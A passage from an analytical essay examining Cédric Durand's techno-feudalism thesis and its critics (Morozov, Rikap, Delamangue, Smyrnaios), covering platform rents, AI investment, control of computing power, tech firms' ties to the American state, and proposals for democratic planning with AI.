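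Morozov also argues that Google produces a product, search results. He compares it with Spotify, which had paid about $10 billion to license music by 2018 and lost $810 million in 2020. Google pays nothing comparable for the web pages it indexes, and its parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion in 2020. He attributes Google's profits largely to this free raw material, and thinks that Durand, like Zuboff, exaggerates the role of users' data. Google does not own the pages, and any company with enough money could index them too.

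Durand treats firms as rentiers if they draw on the pool of surplus value without employing many workers. Morozov objects on theoretical grounds, using the example of an automated car wash. It has no staff, so in Marx's theory its income must come from surplus value that workers produce elsewhere, but Marx would still call that income profit. A firm can therefore get its income from value created by others and still be an ordinary capitalist firm.

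This objection is limited but sound. To show that Google is a rentier, Durand needs to show that competitors cannot enter its market and bring its profits down to a normal level. Morozov's claim that Google, Amazon and Facebook own relatively few intangible assets is weaker, because he relies on their balance sheets, which under accounting rules omit most of the data and software that a company develops for itself.

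In his reply, "Scouting Capital's Frontiers", Durand concedes that the technology firms are innovative and that competition threatens them. But he thinks they invest to gain control. Spending on data centres and research gives them intangible assets that let them coordinate what others do, and the scale of the operation keeps smaller firms out. He also denies that Google sells search results in the ordinary sense. Users get access to a system that their own activity feeds, and the firm's income depends on how much of social life passes through that system.

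Durand cites economy-wide trends as evidence. Investment in rich countries has fallen as a share of GDP over half a century. In the United States, the profits of firms at the 90th percentile rose from 2.1 times the median in the 1970s to more than six times by 2017. These trends fit his hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations, such as the movement of manufacturing to Asia, and investment was already declining before Google was founded. Durand accepts that globalisation and finance are part of the explanation, and that nobody yet has the statistics to test his mechanisms properly.

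Cecilia Rikap, an economist who had already written with Durand on intellectual monopoly, joined the exchange the following year. Her *Capitalism as Usual?* (2023) describes the technology giants as "proactive" rentiers that turn an innovator's temporary advantage into a permanent one but lose it if they stop investing. This answers Morozov's question about research budgets, since a firm can collect rent and still have to spend heavily to protect it.

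Rikap illustrates the argument with Microsoft's research between 2012 and 2021. Microsoft wrote 88% of its 15,170 scientific publications with outside researchers, but shared ownership of only about 1% of its 35,233 patents. She concludes that the company relies on other people's work, much of it publicly funded, and keeps the results. The figures do not prove this, because the patents may come mostly from projects without outside researchers, and anyone can read the papers. To test the claim, a researcher would have to trace individual patents back to joint work.

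Rikap expects intellectual monopoly to slow growth because it stops new techniques from spreading to other firms. But she does not call the system feudal. Workers still produce the surplus and firms still accumulate capital, although a few firms now control production far beyond what they legally own.

### Facts and the word "feudal"

Rikap accepts most of the mechanisms Durand describes without calling them techno-feudalism, so the economic analysis does not depend on the term. Durand and Morozov disagree partly about how to define capitalism. Morozov prefers a broad definition, associated with the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, in which capitalists have always taken wealth by force and privilege as well as by employing people. Under this definition, no discovery about platforms could show that capitalism was ending. The historian Robert Brenner defines capitalism more narrowly, as a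 system in which competition forces firms to become more productive, so a general retreat from production would be a break from capitalism.

Durand proposes that the economy passes from capitalism to techno-feudalism when appropriation exceeds capitalist exploitation, and he says it is uncertain whether this has happened. The threshold is flawed because, in his theory, the rents come largely out of surplus value that wage workers produce. Even if most profits were rents, the economy would still depend on capitalist production to supply them.

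Durand thinks little is lost if the techno-feudal hypothesis is wrong, because the older critique of capitalism would still hold. Morozov fears that talk of feudalism makes ordinary capitalism look good by comparison. This disagreement about political effect matters less for policy than the facts do. Durand and Rikap, in *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, argue that antitrust tools cannot tame the large technology firms. Whether they are right depends on how the firms keep their position, whatever one calls the system.

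A US court ruling from August 2024 contains evidence on both sides of whether a rich competitor could match Google. The federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and that its far greater volume of user queries helped it improve its results. This supports Durand, since a newcomer would need users as well as web pages to produce results as good. But the judge also found that Google had paid Apple and others more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine. This weakens the comparison of users to serfs, because Google would have had little reason to pay so much to keep users who were so firmly attached to it.

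Research budgets show that the firms are investing, but not whether their spending makes the wider economy more productive or mainly protects their position. Morozov renewed his objection in 2025, citing the boom in AI investment, and Durand answered in Contretemps that Morozov was looking at the technology firms without asking how they affect the economy as a whole.

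## Generative AI, computing power and the state, 2024 to 2026

Durand published *Technoféodalisme* two years before ChatGPT appeared and has since written about generative AI mostly in essays. He gives his fullest account in his reply to Morozov, which came out in French in October 2025 as *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?* and in English that December. Between those dates, Jacobin published a debate between the two men, chaired by Susan Watkins, editor of *New Left Review*.

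### Intellectual labour and total subsumption

Durand bases his account of AI on Ernest Mandel, a Marxist economist who wrote *Late Capitalism* in the early 1970s. Mandel expected every workplace to depend more and more on the scientific and technical knowledge of society as a whole, until full automation made the dependence complete. Durand thinks generative AI is now bringing this about for intellectual work. His essay *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, written just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, describes AI as an attempt to centralise what Marx called the "general intellect", the shared knowledge of a society once it becomes a force of production.

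Mandel hoped this development would prepare the way for socialism, but Durand fears it could do the opposite. He cites a draft of *Capital* in which Marx wrote that science, a product of society as a whole, takes the form of a power belonging to capital. The philosopher Étienne Balibar calls the extreme case "total subsumption", in which people would lose all personal identity and autonomy, and any hope of political emancipation.

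Subsumption is Marx's word for the way capital takes control of work. In the first stage, a translator might work for an agency but translate as she always has. In the next, the agency gives her machine drafts to correct, and its software sets her pace and methods. Subsumption becomes total when she also relies on such software outside work, for example to write to her friends or decide how to vote.

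Durand does not try to measure how far this has gone, and studies of AI at work have had different results. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by more for beginners. Workers who had used it still did better during outages, so they had apparently learned from it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found the reverse among doctors in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. Both studies cover particular skills, not the much broader loss of a person's identity.

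### Training data

In his reply to Morozov, Durand does not apply his argument about appropriation to training data, though it seems to fit generative AI, whose developers train their models on text and images that millions of other people produced. He comes closest in the January essay, where he writes that the American technology giants keep learning from the data people generate by using their services. This is the feedback loop from his 2020 book, and it concerns users rather than the people who wrote the books and web pages in a training set.

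Others have extended Durand's argument to generative AI. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, complains that Google's AI search shows readers the contents of his website without sending them there, and compares this to a landowner claiming his wheat harvest. Unlike the wheat, the text is still on his site, but he loses the visitors. The customer-support study contains a clearer case, in which the assistant learned from the conversations of the company's best workers and passed their methods on to beginners, while the best workers gained little from it.

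Morozov's account of Google, which stresses the web pages it indexes for free, fits AI training data better than Durand's does. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, Morozov describes a large language model as a system trained on "cheaply scraped text" and sold through metered access. Public web pages are not scarce in the way Durand says original data are, since any company that can afford to collect them may train on them too. If a few firms still dominate AI, the reason must be something else, such as private data, skilled staff or the cost of computing.

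### AI investment and the wider economy

Morozov argued in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025 that the technology firms behave like any other capitalists, who must invest or die. According to Durand's summary, Morozov pointed out that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and were fighting price wars over AI services. He saw cloud computing as equipment that other companies need for production, much like the machinery Siemens sells.

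The price wars were real, and Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Durand replies that heavy spending reveals little about the kind of competition, since feudal lords also competed through fortifications, military campaigns and lavish parties. In his view, capitalists ordinarily invest to cut costs or meet new needs, while the technology giants invest to make people dependent on them and then charge for it. Low prices are compatible with both aims, and would count against Durand only if they lasted after some competitors had given up.

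The comparison with Siemens also helps Morozov's case less than it seems to, because Durand's book already uses the company as an example of gaining power through data.

Durand argues that Morozov ignores the wider economy, citing two trends across the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States as evidence. Net private investment, which is spending on buildings, equipment and other fixed assets minus the wear on existing ones, collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and has not recovered. Growth in output per hour, he writes, has declined "markedly and continuously" since the mid-1990s. He concludes that payments to technology firms reduce profits in other industries, which then invest less.

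Investment has fallen, but this is weak evidence about technology firms. Private investment includes housing, which boomed in the United States, Spain and Ireland in the years before 2008. The shift to digital equipment also lowers net investment, even when spending stays the same, because the equipment is written off sooner. If a company spends $100 million a year on servers that last five years, then from the fifth year on it writes off $100 million a year and its net investment is zero. If it spent the same amount on buildings that last 50 years, its net investment in the fifth year would still be $90 million.

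Durand is wrong about productivity in the United States. Output per hour there grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, roughly twice as fast as in the two decades before, and many economists attribute much of this to computers. Growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year until 2019 and has been closer to 2% since. A smooth trend line through the whole period hides the boom. Durand's description fits Britain and the euro area much better, and he could reply that they pay tribute to America. His January essay describes Europe as a victim of uneven development. But that reply would not explain the American slowdown after 2004.

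Durand's explanation for low investment also fits poorly with the evidence on profits. If payments to technology firms were squeezing other American companies, those companies' profits should be low. In *Investmentless Growth* (2017), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that American businesses had invested little since the early 2000s even though they were profitable. They attributed this partly to weaker competition. That supports Durand's broader concern about monopoly, but a company with little competition can neglect investment whether or not it pays much to Amazon or Google.

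Durand's figures stop in 2024, before the largest AI spending. The four companies invested about $400 billion in 2025, well above their plans. According to New Left Review, AI investment was the primary driver of American growth that year. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* puts US companies' data centre spending at three quarters of a trillion dollars in one year.

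Only part of this money adds to American GDP, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion for chips from Taiwan, only $3 billion adds directly to American GDP. Morozov is right that the firms are investing on a huge scale, but this does not refute Durand, because construction adds to GDP while it lasts, whether or not the finished data centres make other companies more productive. It is too early to tell whether they will, since new technologies can take many years to raise productivity, as electricity did.

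### Control of computing power

Durand describes the AI boom as a race for "the equipment of capture", his term for data centres, satellite networks and the marketplaces where firms sell cloud services. Most data end up in this infrastructure, and a growing share of economic and social life is coordinated through it. He quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, who credits Google's reach among consumers and companies to its "full stack" approach. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres, trains its own models and offers them in products that billions of people already use.

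Durand cites the computer failure of July 2024, which brought airports, hospitals and banks across the world to a halt, as an example of dependence. He attributes it to Microsoft, but the cause was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike for computers running Microsoft's Windows. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 is a better example, because a fault in one region disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries.

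Model developers have a much less secure position. Some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published one called R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months earlier. The firms with the most users have evidently been unable to keep the knowledge behind their models to themselves for long, which counts against the idea of an intellectual monopoly in models.

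Running a large model takes expensive chips, even if the model is free. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has long relied on Microsoft. These suppliers have also invested in the AI companies they supply. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

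Free models may even strengthen the cloud companies. Amazon can offer DeepSeek's models to its cloud customers and charge for the computers that run them, much as Google gained from giving away Android.

The concentration of computing power supports Durand's claim about dependence, but not his view that data explains it. Nvidia earned $73 billion on sales of about $130 billion in the year to January 2025 by selling chips, without collecting data about people's daily lives. Its customers pay high prices because they have few alternatives.

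In *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism*, the Marxist critic Delamangue (2026) distinguishes ground rent from monopoly rent. The owner of a mine or a field collects ground rent from something nobody can reproduce, while a company collects monopoly rent only as long as a patent, a technical lead or some other barrier keeps competitors out. The French national railway, for instance, lost its monopoly when the law admitted competitors. Delamangue thinks the technology firms collect monopoly rent and must keep investing to protect it, and that Durand confuses the two kinds of rent when he calls the scarcity of data absolute. He notes that these firms account for €127.5 billion of the €876.7 billion spent on research and development in the United States, nearly 15%.

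Delamangue also argues that rent had a different role under feudalism. The rent a lord took from a serf was itself the exploitation, whereas a capitalist landlord or monopolist takes a share of surplus value that workers have already produced for someone else. This is a good reason to avoid the word "feudal", though a "temporary" barrier can still affect customers for decades. *Historical Materialism*, which published the article in English in September 2026, refers readers to Durand's earlier reply to Morozov as an answer. That reply defends the word on other grounds, as a name for dependence, predation and the blurred line between economics and politics.

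### The technology firms and the American state

Durand's political claims concern this blurred line. He points to two orders that Trump signed on his first day back in office. One revoked a Biden order that had required developers of risky AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The other set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) under Elon Musk, with access to the unclassified data of every federal agency. By the end of 2025 Durand had also cited the growing number of government contracts for Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the merging of government records with private data. He also mentions executives of Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who became army officers while keeping their jobs.

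Durand considers private currencies the most important development. Facebook planned one called Libra in the late 2010s, but American regulators stopped it because of the risks to the financial system and the dollar. Trump has encouraged stablecoins, which are digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Durand reports that Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X want to issue their own. He fears that if they did, central banks would lose control of money and governments would lose most of their power over the economy.

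This danger is probably smaller than he suggests. The American stablecoin law of July 2025 requires issuers to hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for every dollar of tokens, so the tokens extend the use of the dollar more than they replace it. The law also bars listed companies outside finance from issuing them unless a committee of senior officials agrees unanimously.

Musk's record in government is also mixed evidence. He had extraordinary access to federal data for several months, but he left in May 2025, quarrelled with Trump, and then faced threats to his companies' government contracts. Jacobin's introduction to the debate describes a reading of the inauguration that fits these events better, in which the technology billionaires had come to pay tribute to Trump.

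In *Beyond techno-feudalism*, Smyrnaios (2026) proposes "digital imperialism" as a better name for the relationship. He considers Durand's version of techno-feudalism more rigorous than Varoufakis's and accepts that it identifies real trends, including digital monopolies and closer ties between economic and political power. But he argues that AI and digital platforms have become inseparable from imperial power, making industry and the military more efficient and shaping the public debate in which people form their opinions. In his working paper, *Au-delà du techno-féodalisme* (2026), he faults techno-feudalism for neglecting politics and ideology.

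That criticism is unfair to Durand's recent essays, which are mostly about politics. Durand himself writes of "a new kind of colonisation" in countries that depend on foreign technology. He and Smyrnaios disagree more about who is in charge. Durand thinks that the technology firms are taking the American state apart, while Smyrnaios sees them as part of its military and industrial power. US controls on chip exports support Smyrnaios's view. Since October 2022 the government has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell to China, which has cost the company billions of dollars in sales. A state that had become the firms' vassal could hardly have done this.

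Delamangue similarly objects that powerful companies have always interfered in politics, citing the Belgian mining company Union Minière, which financed the secession of Katanga from the newly independent Congo in 1960. He calls this imperialism, and argues that economics and politics would merge only if the exploitation of workers became political. By that standard, Palantir's contracts are ordinary lobbying and procurement. But the standard overlooks something new, because Palantir, unlike Union Minière, runs information systems that a government needs to do its own work.

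### Planning with AI

Durand denies that digital technology must lead to techno-feudalism. China also has giant technology firms, but the Communist Party has kept the power to make them serve its development goals. He takes the failure of Libra as evidence that Western governments can also resist. The Chinese example supports his point about technology, but it doesn't show how to prevent domination, since a party that can discipline Alibaba can also use the data for itself.

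In *Beyond Technofeudalism* (2026), a 140-page book, Durand argues that if technology does not decide the outcome, people could use it for other purposes. He distances himself from those who think that capitalism has spoiled digital technology for good. The book grew out of lectures for the Institut La Boétie, the think tank of the French left-wing party La France insoumise. It is almost certainly an English version of *Faut-il se passer du numérique pour sauver la planète ?*, which appeared in the institute's series in February 2025 and describes a "narrow path" to cyber-ecosocialism. According to Williams, Durand argues in the new book that society should use AI more strategically so that it serves everyone.

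Grevet, in *Critique des verticalismes numériques et pistes pour une alternative*, explains how the planning in the French book would work. Durand follows the Austrian economist Otto Neurath, who held that some knowledge exists only locally and some emerges only when a central body combines local information. Villagers know which of their wells is running dry, for example, but it takes records from the whole region to see that the water table is falling. Citizens would first debate what kind of development they want. Digital systems would then gather the local information, including a permanent inventory of the state of nature, and algorithms would calculate how to reach the chosen goals. The plan would mainly direct investment.

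Durand gives Temu, a Chinese shopping site that lowers the price of a product as more of a customer's friends agree to buy it, as one example of how to find out what people need. Grevet objects that Temu promotes consumption for its own sake and ignores that consumers are also workers, who need good-quality work. He wants employees to make decisions in their own companies, and he criticizes Durand's proposals for giving money no role. He also rejects Neurath's idea, which Durand adopts, of a permanent struggle between experts and citizens, arguing that people can deliberate together with expert help.

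Durand puts debate before algorithms to keep the software subordinate. In his essay on socialism and AI, Morozov makes an argument against Aaron Benanav, another theorist of planning, that applies to any such order. Morozov argues that people form their values partly by using a technology, so they cannot settle those values in advance and then apply them to it. Talking to chatbots, for example, became part of everyday life without anyone voting for it. He would rather have cities, cooperatives and communities build many different AI systems and find out which ones are worth keeping. Durand could adopt much of this by reopening the debate whenever the tools change people's minds.

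A planning office would need the kind of data that Durand fears in private hands. Detailed records of what people buy, how they travel and how much energy they use would help it plan, but would also let a later government watch its opponents. Durand's own criticism of DOGE shows how quickly the people in charge can change. Debating the plan's goals would not prevent such surveillance, so citizens would also need limits on what the office may collect and a way to enforce them. AI also harms the environment, as Durand acknowledges of digital technology in general. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

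Williams finds little detail in the book about life under cyber-ecosocialism, but Durand is more specific about how to get there. He proposes an "anti-techno-feudal front" of the left, other democratic forces and capitalists in conflict with the technology giants. He also proposes digital protectionism and cooperation between countries that want their own technology. If a government cannot nationalise the giants, he argues, it should at least put its representatives on their boards.

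Delamangue objects that this front would suspend the struggle between workers and employers to fight monopolies first. He asks whether the left is supposed to welcome Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, as an ally. He also thinks the state is not a neutral partner, because it depends on capitalists for investment. Durand would fight monopolies first because he thinks technology firms may soon leave governments unable to carry out any left-wing programme. That order makes sense for Durand, whose own programme depends on a state that can plan. But a company that joins the front to pay less for cloud services has no reason to stay once the government starts to plan the company's own investments.
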